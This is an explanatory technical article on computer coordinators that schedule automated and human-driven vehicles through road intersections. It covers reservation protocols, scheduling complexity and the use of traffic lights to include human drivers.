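# Coordinator-based intersection management for mixed traffic of automated and human-driven vehicles, and its safety

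## What is an intersection coordinator, and why would anyone want one?

An intersection coordinator, which many papers call an intersection manager, is a roadside computer that decides which vehicles may cross an intersection and when. For example, five vehicles might be approaching a four-way crossing in a country that drives on the right. Three of them drive themselves and exchange radio messages with the coordinator. The one from the south will go straight on, the one from the north will turn left, and the one from the west will turn right. People are driving the other two, a car from the east and a van behind the automated vehicle from the south. The coordinator has received the destinations of the three automated vehicles but nothing from the two human drivers.

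Coordinating the three automated vehicles alone would be easy. The paths of the vehicles from the south and west never meet, so those two can cross at the same time. The vehicle from the north must turn left across the path of the one from the south, so it gets a slightly later time. The car from the east disrupts this plan, and only its driver knows which way it will go. It would be in the way of one automated vehicle if it turned right, two if it went straight, and all three if it turned left.

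A connected automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges messages with the coordinator over a vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) link, a two-way radio connection between a vehicle and roadside equipment. A human-driven vehicle (HDV) normally has no link to the coordinator. In mixed traffic, both kinds use the same lanes and the same intersection. Because an HDV sends no messages, the coordinator has to locate it through roadside perception, which means cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) at the intersection. These sensors can measure the HDV's position and speed, but the only sign of which way it will go is its turn indicator, which the driver may forget to use.

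The coordinator allocates road space to vehicles. A conflict zone is an area that vehicles on two different paths both need, so only one path may use it at a time. A standard four-way crossing allows 12 movements (left, straight and right from each approach), and the survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (Zhong, Nejad and Lee, 2020) counts 16 points where those movements conflict. Some designers treat the whole intersection as one zone and admit a single vehicle at a time, which is simple but wastes most of the space. Others divide it into a grid of tiles or work with the conflict points directly.

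A reservation is a stretch of intersection space and time set aside for one vehicle. On a chart of position against time, each vehicle traces a line, and a set of reservations is feasible if no two lines meet after a safety buffer is added around each. The coordinator grants the reservation, and the CAV does its own steering and braking. The instruction sent with the reservation can be as loose as a time window at a few points or as tight as a full speed profile.

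### What a traffic light does

A traffic light assigns the same conflict zones to whole groups of vehicles at once. During a green, all vehicles arriving from the south and the north may use the zones on their paths for, say, half a minute, and then the cross street has the green. Drivers don't have to announce a destination, and anyone who can see the light can follow it. On a plain green, drivers must still resolve one conflict themselves, since those turning left have to wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic. Zhong and colleagues describe signals as separating groups of vehicles and reservations as separating individual vehicles.

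Wholesale allocation costs time, and a little algebra shows how much. In 2004 two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, Dresner and Stone, in *Multiagent Traffic Management*, worked out the least delay that a light can cause. Let P be the length of the full cycle and α the fraction of it that is green for a given direction. A car that arrives at a random moment meets a green with probability α and loses nothing. With probability 1 − α it meets a red, which lasts (1 − α)P in all and on average has half of that still to run. The expected delay is therefore

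½(1 − α)²P

and the longest possible wait is (1 − α)P. With a 60-second cycle that is green half the time, the average is 7.5 seconds and the maximum 30. Real delays are longer, because the formula leaves out queues and assumes that each car reaches the line at full speed just as the light changes. The volume of cross traffic appears nowhere in it. A driver who meets a red at three in the morning waits just as long for an empty road as for a full one, and this is the waste that a coordinator could in principle remove.

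### Crashes and lost time

People who propose coordinators give two reasons, and the first is to reduce crashes. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US government's road agency, attributes roughly a quarter of US traffic deaths and about half of traffic injuries to intersections. The table in FHWA's *About Intersection Safety* lists 12,036 intersection deaths in 2022, out of 42,514 on all roads. About a third of the intersection deaths, 4,204, happened where there were already traffic lights, and 1,272 of those involved someone running a red light. Deaths involving red-light running were 46 percent higher than in 2018.

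The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which keeps the national crash records, has newer data that count vehicles instead of deaths. The tables in its *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* imply that about 50 percent of vehicles in police-reported crashes that year crashed at an intersection or in traffic connected with one. The share was 55 percent for crashes with injuries and 30 percent for fatal ones. About half of the vehicles in these intersection crashes were at a traffic signal. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts deaths on all US roads in 2025 at 36,640, about 6.7 percent fewer than in 2024. If the usual quarter of these deaths occurred at intersections, that would be about 9,000.

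Europe's share looks lower, at 18 percent of EU road deaths according to the European Commission's *Junctions Facts and Figures Report* (2024). The comparison is loose because FHWA also counts crashes at driveways. More relevant here, 63 percent of junction deaths in the EU involve vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians and cyclists. They have no V2I link either, and a coordinator that schedules only cars doesn't directly help them.

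A coordinator could address only part of the problem these totals measure. The most obvious candidates are collisions in which two vehicles enter the same conflict zone because a driver failed to notice something or misjudged someone. Some evidence, though old, suggests that such errors are common. Zhong and colleagues cite a US survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, in which inadequate surveillance, meaning that a driver did not look properly, accounted for 44.1 percent of intersection crashes, and a false assumption about what someone else would do accounted for another 8.4 percent. A computer that tracks every approaching vehicle ought to help with both, but it might not when people are still driving many of those vehicles.

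The most direct figures on time lost at signals come from the traffic-data company INRIX. Its *2026 Traffic Signals Scorecard* (Remias, Darrat and Pishue, 2026) covers 10.6 billion crossings at 276,880 US signals. The average vehicle lost 20.1 seconds per signal to control delay, the extra time that a traffic control device adds to a trip. State averages ranged from 12.6 seconds in Wyoming to 28.8 in the District of Columbia, and 58.1 percent of vehicles got through without stopping. Assuming five signals on each peak-hour trip to work, INRIX estimated that commuters nationwide lose a total of about 4.3 million hours in a single one-way commute.

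The Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *2025 Urban Mobility Report* (Schrank, Albert and colleagues, 2025) estimates that American drivers and passengers lost 9.8 billion hours to congestion in 2024, or 63 hours for each car commuter. This much larger figure is often cited in this context, but it includes freeways, which have no crossings to coordinate, so it is a poor guide to how much time better intersections could save. Some of the control delay at signals is also unavoidable, because crossing streams must be kept apart and pedestrians need time to walk.

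### Where the idea came from

Besides analysing the traffic light, Dresner and Stone proposed a replacement for it. In their scheme, each car asks in advance to reserve the tiles of the intersection it will need. If another car has already reserved one of them, the car slows down and asks again. They credit a similar, earlier system by Kolodko and Vlacic, which treated the whole intersection as a single tile and had already run on real autonomous vehicles. The 2004 paper added the finer grid and a measured comparison with ordinary signals.

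On a simulated crossing with one lane in each direction, cars lost an average of 0.016 seconds under reservations and 5.8 seconds under a traffic light with a 20-second cycle. With six lanes in each direction, the figures were 0.025 and 5.4. The paper describes this as two to three hundred times better than traffic lights. But cars entered the simulation at an average of only about 180 an hour from each direction, so two cars seldom needed the same tile at the same moment. Such thin traffic shows reservations at their best, because a traffic light makes cars wait even when the road is empty. In heavier traffic, the reservation system kept working at volumes that had overwhelmed lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds, but it broke down erratically once it was overloaded.

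The simulation was also simplified. No car could turn, all of them travelled at roughly the same speed, and none could change speed inside the intersection. Most importantly, a computer drove every car. Dresner and Stone considered only control policies with zero probability of a collision "as long as the driving agents follow the protocols correctly". Software can plausibly meet that condition most of the time, but human drivers sometimes run red lights.

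Mixed traffic became a subject in its own right in 2006 and 2007, when the same two researchers published designs that admitted human drivers. Their later journal article, *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, includes an extension of this kind, again tested in simulation. It also notes that a reservation system can imitate a traffic light or a stop sign, so an intersection can switch between the old method and the new one. As late as 2020, Zhong and colleagues found that, with only a few exceptions, designs for autonomous intersection management were not compatible with human-driven vehicles. They also warned that the transition to fully automated traffic could take decades. Most of the designs were therefore for traffic that might not exist until long after anyone wanted to install them.

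### Adaptive lights and vehicles that negotiate

Two other technologies often go by similar names. One is the adaptive traffic light, which measures the traffic and changes its own timing, for instance by holding a green for a long queue. Researchers were working on such lights well before 2004. Dresner and Stone describe a 1999 design by Roozemond in which neighbouring intersections shared their data, predicted the traffic and adjusted their signals, all for cars with human drivers. CAVs can make these lights better because their position reports are much richer than the readings from magnetic loops buried in the road, but the output is still a change in signal timing.

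Unlike an adaptive traffic light, a coordinator can give different instructions to two vehicles travelling one behind the other in the same lane. It can grant the first a crossing time and hold back the second, whereas a light can only show both the same colour. The closest exception is a signal that turns green for an approaching ambulance or bus, but that green also applies to every other vehicle in the lane. A coordinator may also use lamps to instruct human drivers, so roadside lamps don't distinguish the two systems.

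Vehicles can also settle the order among themselves, without a coordinator. Human drivers do this at an all-way stop, where the first to arrive goes first and, if two arrive together, the one on the right has priority. CAVs could do the same by radio, broadcasting their expected arrival times and all applying one agreed rule. Nobody would have to pay for a computer at every crossing, and no single machine's failure could stop the whole system. But the vehicles would all need to receive the same messages to reach the same answer, and they could detect an HDV only with their own sensors, whose view a truck might block. A central coordinator keeps one record of which vehicle holds which conflict zone, and its cameras can cover the whole crossing from above.

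Even with that view, the car from the east remains a problem, as Dresner and Stone recognized in 2004. Their system was efficient because a computer can control a car precisely, and its margins for error were too small for a human driver. Wider margins would let human drivers use the intersection but reduce the efficiency that had justified the system. Dresner and Stone suggested that the intersection could make some extra room for each human driver if there were only a few. If a large percentage of drivers were human, "a traffic light would probably be more appropriate".

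At the crossing with five vehicles, the coordinator can command three. It can signal the other two, whose drivers may not obey, predict what they will do from their speed and position, or keep every zone they might enter clear. Each reservation it grants to a CAV depends on one of these three methods working.

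## How does a coordinator turn a destination into a trajectory?

A CAV requests a crossing time, and the coordinator either grants one with conditions or rejects the request. Dresner and Stone set out the messages for this exchange in 2005, and their 2008 article, *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, lists every field in those messages.

The vehicle first sends the coordinator a Request, which has 15 fields. Four describe the requested crossing: arrival time, arrival lane, speed on arrival and direction of turn. The destination thus appears only as a turn at this one intersection. Two more fields are an identification number and a flag for emergency vehicles. The other nine describe the vehicle, including its length and width, its maximum acceleration and braking, the positions of its axles, and how far and how fast its front wheels can turn. The coordinator needs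 these because it will simulate the crossing, and a long van sweeps over different ground from a small car.

If the coordinator agrees, it sends a Confirm containing a reservation number, the vehicle's arrival time, lane and speed, how early or late it may arrive, and a list of accelerations to follow inside the intersection. Each entry gives a rate and a duration, so a list might specify 2 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, then no acceleration for one second. The coordinator also chooses the lane in which the vehicle will leave, because it has more information about the other traffic than the vehicle does. The terms in a Confirm can differ from those requested, and they stand unless the vehicle cancels them.

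A Reject message offers no alternative, but it includes a yes-or-no field for whether the vehicle must stop at the line before asking again. A vehicle that already has a reservation can send a Change-Request to swap it for another, and if the coordinator refuses, the old reservation remains valid. The vehicle sends Cancel to give up a reservation and Done to report that it has crossed, so the coordinator can delete the record. Done can also carry statistics such as the vehicle's delay. The coordinator acknowledges both Cancel and Done messages.

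No vehicle may enter the intersection without a reservation, and a vehicle that has one must make every reasonable effort to follow its terms. In return, the coordinator guarantees that no cross-traffic will interfere. A vehicle that receives no reply has no reservation, so a lost message should delay the vehicle rather than cause a crash.

The vehicle has to estimate its own arrival time, which is awkward when it is stuck behind something slow. Dresner and Stone's simulated cars switched between two assumptions. An "optimistic" car assumed that it could speed up at once and asked for the earliest possible slot. After missing a reservation it became "pessimistic" and assumed that it would stay at its current speed. According to the article's text, this cut the number of messages and reservations. The averages in moderate traffic were about 561 messages and 166 reservations in one case and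 about 6 messages and one reservation in the other. (The table labels the larger pair as the result with the refinement, apparently by mistake.)

### First come, first served

The messages don't include how the coordinator reaches its decisions, so it can change its method without telling the vehicles. The method that Dresner and Stone developed furthest is first come, first served. *LIDSA* (2026) proposes a different kind of coordinator but describes this policy as the basis for many extensions. It criticizes reservation methods for not naturally accounting for intent or priority.

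The policy uses the n-by-n grid of tiles from the 2004 design. When a Request arrives, the coordinator simulates the crossing in small time steps. At each step it works out which tiles the vehicle would cover and checks whether another vehicle has already reserved any of them for that moment. In the first simulation, the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can from the moment it enters, up to its maximum speed. If that causes a conflict, the coordinator simulates the crossing again at a constant speed. If that fails too, it sends a Reject, so each Request requires at most two simulations.

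A finer n × n grid wastes less space, but the computation grows with the square of n. Small odd values of n can also lengthen delays. On a road with two lanes in each direction, a 3 × 3 grid produced longer delays than a 2 × 2 grid, and 5 × 5 did worse than 4 × 4. With an odd number of rows, cars travelling in opposite directions both need the middle row, even though their paths never meet.

If the coordinator handles requests strictly in the order they arrive, cars can keep the one at the front of their lane from getting a reservation. If the front car fails to get a slot and slows down, the cars behind it reserve tiles that it needs, on the assumption that they will soon speed up again. They eventually cancel because the front car is in their way, but by then another follower may have made a new reservation, so the front car is still waiting.

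Dresner and Stone's remedy is to estimate how far away each requesting car is. If the current time is t and the car proposes to arrive at time tₐ with speed vₐ, its reservation distance is

vₐ(tₐ − t)

Each lane has a limit on reservation distance, which is a car's arrival speed multiplied by the time until it arrives. The limit starts at infinity. When the coordinator rejects a car after simulating its crossing, it lowers the limit to that car's distance and then refuses any car with a greater distance without running a simulation. For example, a front car due in 2 seconds at 10 m/s has a reservation distance of 20 m. If its request fails, the coordinator immediately refuses a follower due in 3 seconds at 15 m/s, whose distance is 45 m. Once the front car has its reservation, the limit returns to infinity. A car waiting at the line has a distance of zero, so no car behind it can get a reservation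 first.

This depends on every car sending requests. An HDV at the head of the lane sends none, so it never lowers the limit, and CAVs behind it can keep reserving tiles they cannot reach in time.

To avoid overloading the coordinator, a separate rule makes a rejected car wait before sending a new request. The wait is half a second or half the time left until the car's proposed arrival, whichever is shorter. It shrinks as the car gets closer, so the nearest cars can retry most often.

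### One tile, two cars

Suppose a crossing is 20 m square and divided into tiles 5 m wide, one for each lane. Car A, which is 5 m long, comes from the south in the inner of two lanes at the speed limit of 15 m/s. Its front bumper enters the crossing at t = 4.0 s. The third tile on its path lies 10 to 15 m past the entry line. The front bumper reaches that tile 10/15 = 0.67 s after entry. The rear bumper leaves it 20/15 = 1.33 s after entry, when the front has gone 20 m. Car A therefore occupies the tile from 4.67 s to 5.33 s.

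Car B, of the same length and speed, comes from the east in its own inner lane. The same tile is the second on its path, 5 to 10 m from its line. If B enters at time T, it occupies the tile from T + 0.33 s to T + 1.00 s. Both cars are already at the speed limit, so the two acceleration schedules have the same effect.

Suppose B asks to enter at 4.5 s. It would need the tile from 4.83 s to 5.50 s, but A is still there, so the coordinator sends a Reject. B slows a little on the approach, speeds up again and asks for 5.1 s. Now it needs the tile from 5.43 s to 6.10 s, and the coordinator can accept the request. A's reservation prevents B from entering at any time between 3.67 s and 5.00 s, a window of 1.33 seconds.

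The gap between the two cars is 0.1 seconds, in which B travels 1.5 m. If A ran slightly late, they would collide. A safety buffer requires the tile to be free for some time before and after B uses it. With a buffer of 0.25 seconds on each side, B could enter at 5.1 s only if the tile were free from 5.18 s to 6.35 s. That period overlaps with A's time on the tile, so the coordinator would refuse the request. The earliest entry behind A is now 5.25 s, and the blocked period grows to 1.83 seconds.

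Larger buffers can block B for much longer. The human drivers in Dresner and Stone's simulation stay two seconds behind the car in front. If the coordinator left a two-second buffer on each side here, it would block B for 5.33 seconds, four times as long as with no buffer.

A buffer measured in time covers less road the slower a car moves. It also extends only along the direction of travel, so it does not protect against a car that drifts sideways. Dresner and Stone therefore add a small fixed margin around the vehicle, which also protects slow cars.

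The coordinator uses a longer time buffer on the tiles at the edge of the crossing. A car turning right slowly may leave just ahead of a fast car going straight, which could then hit it from behind beyond the crossing. Requiring a full following interval on every tile would prevent this, but it would also rule out the close passes that make reservations efficient. Requiring it only at the edge separates cars that leave by the same lane and hardly affects the others.

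### Deadlock at low speed

In heavy traffic, the 2004 version's ban on changing speed inside the intersection could bring every vehicle to a halt.

The trouble was easiest to see when the whole intersection was a single tile. A 5 m car has to travel 25 m to clear a 20 m crossing, which takes 1.7 seconds at 15 m/s, 5 seconds at 5 m/s and 25 seconds at 1 m/s. A car that couldn't get a slot slowed down while it waited, and when it got one, it had to cross at that low speed. It therefore held the intersection for longer, which made the next car more likely to have to slow down too. In light traffic, a lull would eventually let the system recover, but in heavy traffic the cars moved more and more slowly until their reservations were so long that they overflowed the memory of the computer running the simulation.

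In 2005 Dresner and Stone identified a second cause on the approach road. Once a car had made a reservation, it had to hold its speed until it reached the line, which slowed the cars behind it too.

The later version removes both restrictions. A car can approach in any way that gets it there on schedule, and it can accelerate inside the intersection. A stationary car that accelerates at 3 m/s² clears the same 25 m in about 4.1 seconds, which is why the coordinator tries full acceleration first. To keep cars from creeping across, the later version also rejects any constant-speed crossing below 10 m/s.

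### How much should the coordinator prescribe?

An acceleration schedule is one of several ways to tell a vehicle how to cross. The table lists other designs, which prescribe more or less, starting with the strictest.

| Instruction | What the coordinator fixes | What the vehicle decides |
|---|---|---|
| Complete optimised trajectory | Position and speed at every moment, from part-way along the approach to the exit | How to steer and brake to follow it |
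| Acceleration schedule | Arrival time and speed, then each acceleration inside the crossing | How to drive the approach |
| Arrival slot | When a vehicle or group enters and when it must be clear | Its own speed profile, within safety limits |
| Time windows | The earliest entry to a conflict zone and the latest exit from it | Everything else about its speed |

In *Data-Driven Distributed Intersection Management for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Gadginmath and Tallapragada, 2020), a newly arrived vehicle first plans its own approach, but it must always be able to stop before the line. If its strongest braking is b and the remaining distance is x, its speed may not exceed √(2bx). With braking of 3 m/s², the limit is 11 m/s at 20 m from the line and 5.5 m/s at 5 m. Every three seconds, the coordinator sends each vehicle that has arrived since the last round a trajectory for the rest of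 its journey. It chooses trajectories that carry the vehicles as far as possible in a fixed time, and it can also penalise strong acceleration and sudden changes in acceleration, which passengers find uncomfortable.

According to the paper, the vehicles could do nearly all of this calculation themselves. Each vehicle would still have to follow its trajectory closely, because the next vehicle plans around it.

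Precise instructions of this kind have now been used outside simulation, at least on a small scale. In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026), researchers in Bologna describe a demonstration with one-tenth-scale cars. The cars exchange messages with a central controller to set a speed profile that takes them through the intersection without stopping.

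A coordinator that assigns an arrival slot leaves much more of the trajectory to the vehicle. In *Hierarchical-distributed optimized coordination of intersection traffic*, Tallapragada and Cortés (2016) group nearby cars in each lane into "bubbles". The coordinator gives each bubble a time to reach the crossing and reserves the crossing for as long as the bubble could need. Each car then drives itself, using one controller to aim for the right arrival time when the road ahead is clear and another to keep a safe distance when it gets close to the car in front. The coordinator can revise a bubble's slot until the bubble is 70 m from the crossing. That is enough distance for a car to brake to a stop from the 60 km/h limit and get back up to 48 km/h before the line.

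This freedom reduces capacity. In the simulations, the target interval between cars reaching the crossing was 1.23 seconds. Because each car did its own driving, the coordinator had to plan for the guaranteed maximum of 1.58 seconds. A bubble of three cars therefore reserved the crossing for about 4.7 seconds, and the system could handle at most about 38 cars a minute, compared with nearly 49 at the target interval.

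Time windows, which a project in Ulm, Germany, has used, are even looser. The coordinator might tell car B from the earlier example to use the shared tile between 5.6 s and 7.6 s. B needs only 0.67 seconds at full speed, but it can follow any speed profile that takes it in and out within those two seconds, down to an average of 5 m/s. The drawback is that no other vehicle can use the tile for the full two seconds.

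*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* already allows loose instructions of this kind. A Confirm message can allow any arrival speed, leave the list of accelerations empty, and set wide early and late tolerances. Dresner and Stone's coordinator imitates a traffic light this way, using the tolerances to mark the beginning and end of the green phase.

Looser instructions probably suit mixed traffic better. If an HDV brakes, the CAV behind it cannot keep to an exact speed profile, but it may still cross the intersection within a wide time window. A human driver could not follow a list of accelerations at all.

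### Why the best order is hard to find

First come, first served keeps vehicles in order of arrival even when a different order would be better. *Scheduling Autonomous Vehicle Platoons Through an Unregulated Intersection* (Besa Vial, Devanny and colleagues, 2016) describes a case with platoons, groups of vehicles that travel close together. A long platoon that takes 10 seconds to cross is ready now, and a short one that takes 1 second will arrive on the other road in 1 second. If the long platoon goes first, the short one waits 9 seconds, whereas letting the short one go first makes the long one wait only 2 seconds. But the crossing then becomes free after 12 seconds instead of 11, which could delay the next vehicles, so the better order depends on traffic that is still some way off.

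Once somebody has fixed the order, finding the times is comparatively easy, since each vehicle can go as soon as the conflicting ones before it have cleared. The difficulty is the number of orders. N vehicles can cross in N! orders (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), which is 40,320 for eight vehicles. Cars in the same lane can't overtake, and this rules out most of them. With N₁ to N₄ vehicles on four single-lane approaches, the number left is

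N! / (N₁! N₂! N₃! N₄!)

This gives 2,520 possible orders for eight vehicles, two on each approach, and about 11.7 billion for twenty, five on each approach. Some exact methods may have to go through a list of this kind. The method in *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (2016) tries one order after another until it finds a safe schedule, and if there is none, it has to try them all.

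A cleverer algorithm might avoid the list, but results from complexity theory are mixed on whether one exists. In *On the Complexity of an Unregulated Traffic Crossing*, Dasler and Mount (2015) proved that deciding whether a set of vehicles can all cross without a collision before their individual deadlines is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case. The proof encodes a logic problem as traffic. A pair of vehicles represents each true-or-false variable, and the variable's value depends on which vehicle waits at the start and which at the end. Crossing vehicles carry these values to places where a false statement would force a collision.

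That construction needs many crossing points, so, as Besa Vial and colleagues note, it does not cover a single intersection. They studied that case separately, aiming to minimize the longest delay. For two one-way roads that cross, they found a fast method that sets a maximum acceptable delay and lets whichever platoon arrives first go first, unless this would delay the other beyond the limit. If the method produces no valid schedule, none exists for that limit, so a search over different limits finds the shortest workable one.

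With more lanes, they use dynamic programming, which records how many platoons have crossed from each lane but not the order in which they crossed. If four lanes merge and each has five platoons, there are only 6⁴ = 1,296 such states, compared with 11.7 billion possible orders. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of lanes, and twelve lanes of five platoons would have about 2.2 billion. When the number of merging lanes has no fixed limit and the intersection also has two-way cross traffic, the problem is again NP-complete.

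So a small intersection is manageable in theory, but this model simplifies the coordinator's task, because every platoon is known in advance and is either waiting or crossing. A real coordinator has to fit trajectories to each vehicle's limits while new vehicles keep arriving. In Gadginmath and Tallapragada's formulation, every possible crossing order needs its own trajectory optimisation, and the number of orders grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

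### Shortcuts

Grouping vehicles into bubbles makes the scheduling problem smaller. Tallapragada and Cortés schedule at most eight bubbles at a time, however many cars these contain. They search the possible orders by branch and bound, which builds an order one bubble at a time and abandons it once even its best possible completion would be worse than a complete order already found. Scheduling eight bubbles typically took about one second on an ordinary laptop processor, and the schedule needed updating only every 3.77 seconds.

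Gadginmath and Tallapragada replace the search with a score. They score only the front unscheduled vehicle in each lane, adding weighted measures of how far it has come, how fast it is going, how long it has been there and how much traffic is behind it. They subtract points if it would have to wait for conflicting vehicles to clear. The vehicle with the highest score gets the next trajectory, and the process repeats. As traffic grew, the computing time per vehicle stayed nearly constant, while it rose exponentially for the full optimisation. The results were only slightly worse than the full optimisation's when they ran both. But they tuned the weights through simulation and used different weights for different comparisons, so a real intersection would presumably need its own tuning.

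*A Convex Optimal Control Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Intersection Crossing* (2022) uses two levels. The upper level solves a simplified version of the whole problem to get a crossing order, and the lower level then finds the best trajectories for that order.

The most recent of these methods, presented by Akbari and Thunberg (2025) in *Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations*, plans for two vehicles at a time. It plots one vehicle's progress along the horizontal axis and the other's along the vertical. Each conflict zone becomes a rectangle whose points represent both vehicles being in the zone at once. The plan is the shortest line from the bottom left to the top right that avoids every rectangle. If the line passes below a rectangle, the vehicle on the horizontal axis uses that zone first, and if it passes above, the other vehicle does. The method then treats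 this plan as a single vehicle and combines it with a third, and so on, so N vehicles need only N − 1 of these small problems.

The result depends on the sequence in which the method adds the vehicles, and the number of sequences to try in order to find the best one grows factorially. Eight vehicles have 20,160 sequences, and trying them all took 604 seconds. A variant that first combines vehicles in pairs, and then pairs of pairs, has only 315 sequences and took 15 seconds. The full search came within 1.2 percent of a theoretical lower bound, and the variant came within 2 percent. Akbari and Thunberg report that a single random sequence also usually gives very good results, and based on the timings, this would take about 0.03 seconds.

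For mixed traffic, finding a schedule quickly is likely to be more useful than finding one that is one or two percent better. These scheduling methods assume that vehicles will follow the plan, but an HDV can disrupt it at any moment by braking or turning unexpectedly. The coordinator then needs a new crossing order before the next CAV is too close to stop.

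## How can traffic lights carry the coordinator's decisions to human drivers?

Drivers without a radio link cannot receive the coordinator's Confirm or Reject messages, but they know what red and green lights mean. *Human-Usable and Emergency Vehicle–Aware Control Policies for Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2006) therefore opens the reservation system to human drivers by letting the coordinator operate the traffic lights, which many intersections already have. Pedestrians and cyclists could use ordinary push-button signals, although Dresner and Stone did not build that part.

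In this scheme, a green light works as a standing reservation. While it is on, the coordinator keeps clear every tile that a vehicle from that lane might use, even when none is coming. The coordinator doesn't have to detect HDVs or predict their turns, and drivers only have to obey the light as they do now. However, a green light for an empty lane blocks as much space as one for a full lane. Later designs aim to recover that space, but they require more information about the HDVs or place more demands on their drivers.

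### Crossing on red

Dresner and Stone call their policy FCFS-Light because it combines first come, first served with traffic lights. The coordinator contains a "light model", which switches the lamps and can work out what colour each one will show at a future time. When a CAV sends a Request, the coordinator looks up the colour that the light for the CAV's lane will show when the CAV arrives.

- If the light will be green, the coordinator confirms the request at once.
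- If it will be yellow, the coordinator rejects it.
- If it will be red, the coordinator runs its usual tile check, and it also rejects the request if a lane with a green or yellow light could be using any of the tiles.

A CAV can therefore cross on red through whatever space is left, while an HDV at a red light always waits. Dresner and Stone compare the CAV's permission to cross to the American rule that lets drivers turn right on red, extended to every other safe movement.

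Each light has its own set of off-limits tiles. For a left-turn lane, these are all the tiles a vehicle turning left from that lane could cover. They stay off limits through green and yellow and become available as soon as the light turns red. The policy has no clearance period after yellow, so the yellow has to last long enough for a vehicle already in the intersection to leave it.

At 15 m/s, the car in the earlier examples needs 1.7 seconds to clear the crossing. If the yellow lasts three seconds, a driver who enters during the first 1.3 seconds will clear it before the light turns red. A driver who enters half a second before red will still be inside for 1.2 seconds after it, when a CAV may already hold a reservation for the same tiles. Keeping the tiles off limits for a second or two after the light turns red would prevent this conflict.

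Dresner and Stone (2007), in *Sharing the Road*, dropped the separate rule for requests made during yellow and put them through the tile check too. This should usually give the same answer, since the lane's own tiles are still off limits during yellow.

### All lanes or one lane

The amount of space left for CAVs depends on how many lanes have a green light at once. In the all-lanes model, each approach in turn gets a green light in all its lanes while the other three have red. Drivers turning left don't have to look for a gap in oncoming traffic, because it is stationary. But vehicles from the green approach may leave in any direction, so their paths cover most of the crossing. Dresner and Stone found that CAVs facing a red light could then only turn right.

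The single-lane model gives a green to one lane at a time. The left-turn lane from the north might go first, then the through lane, then the right-turn lane, and then the lanes of the next approach. This keeps far fewer tiles off limits at any moment.

At the crossing with five vehicles, suppose the car from the east has a green light. If its approach has only one lane, the driver could go in any direction, so all three CAVs have to wait. If each movement has its own lane, a green for the right-turn lane blocks only the CAV from the south, and the CAVs from the north and west can cross in the meantime.

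Human drivers wait longer under the single-lane model than under the all-lanes model. An intersection with three lanes on each of four approaches needs twelve greens per cycle under the single-lane model and four under the all-lanes model. If every green lasted 10 seconds, with no time lost between them, each lane would have 10 seconds of green in every 120 instead of every 40. Dresner and Stone therefore used the single-lane model only when fewer than 10 percent of drivers were human. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) warns more generally that control aimed only at overall efficiency can systematically disadvantage human drivers. In the extreme case, a coordinator that kept every light red would be running plain first come, first served, and any HDV would wait at the line indefinitely.

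The coordinator can change from one light model to the other without emptying the intersection. It finds the latest time at which any vehicle it has approved may still be inside, say 20 seconds from now. The old policy decides requests to arrive before that time, approving none that would run past it, and the new policy decides the rest. Only one policy handles each request, so the changeover is safe if both policies are. *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) gives a formal safety proof for another design that uses traffic lights.

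### Clearing space only for drivers who are there

*A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (Sharon and Stone, 2017), from the same research group, adds sensors. It defines a "green trajectory" as a path that the lights permit. A green trajectory is active only if an HDV is on it or in the lane leading to it. The paper's protocol, Hybrid Autonomous Intersection Management (H-AIM), lets a CAV facing a red light cross a green trajectory that isn't active. H-AIM can approve every request that FCFS-Light would approve and some that it would refuse.

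The sensors only need to count the vehicles in each lane. The coordinator compares this count with the number of vehicles in the lane that have sent requests. If there are three vehicles and only two have sent requests, it assumes that a human is driving the third. When a CAV's message is lost, the coordinator mistakes the CAV for an HDV, which wastes space but does no harm.

Sharon and Stone's claim that the coordinator can never make the opposite mistake, overlooking an approaching HDV, is true only if the sensors and the radio cover the same vehicles. In their simulation, a CAV can contact the coordinator from 200 m away. If the sensors reached only 100 m, they would detect an HDV at 80 m but not a CAV at 150 m. The coordinator would count one vehicle and one request, and conclude that no HDV was coming. To prevent this, it would have to ignore requests from vehicles that the sensors couldn't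 yet detect. Lane changes could also cause errors about which paths are active, so H-AIM forbids human drivers to change lanes within sensor range.

An HDV might also arrive in an empty green lane after a CAV has received permission to cross that lane's path, so the simulated coordinator never approves an entry more than 3.5 seconds ahead. If the CAV then takes two seconds to cross, an HDV driving at the simulation's speed limit of 25 m/s covers about 138 m in the total 5.5 seconds, and the sensors have to detect it from that distance.

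H-AIM still cannot tell where an HDV is going, so it treats every movement the HDV's lane allows as possible. An HDV in a lane for going straight or turning right makes both paths active. If the lane becomes right-turn only, the straight path is no longer active and CAVs can use that space. Sharon and Stone tested rules that allowed human drivers only one movement per lane and gave CAVs more choice. Under such rules, human drivers would have to pick the correct lane early and stay in it, and they might see an automated car make a turn forbidden to them.

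FCFS-Light and H-AIM also depend on knowing the future colour of every light. This is easy with a fixed cycle, but an actuated signal lengthens or shortens its greens as vehicles arrive. *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles* (Parks-Young and Sharon, 2022) adapts H-AIM to actuated and adaptive signals by computing safety bounds on the signal timing.

### Requests on a driver's behalf

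Better sensors would let the coordinator treat each HDV as a virtual CAV. It would measure the vehicle's position and speed, fill in a Request for it and reserve tiles as usual. The coordinator would then block space only around the time the HDV was due, a period that could be much shorter than a whole green phase.

These reservations would have to cover more time and space than the vehicle would actually use. In the earlier example, car B needed the shared tile for 0.67 seconds. If the coordinator could predict an HDV's arrival only to within a second either way, it would have to hold the tile for 2.67 seconds. If the lane allowed more than one movement, the coordinator would also have to reserve a path for each and release the unused paths once the driver had committed to one.

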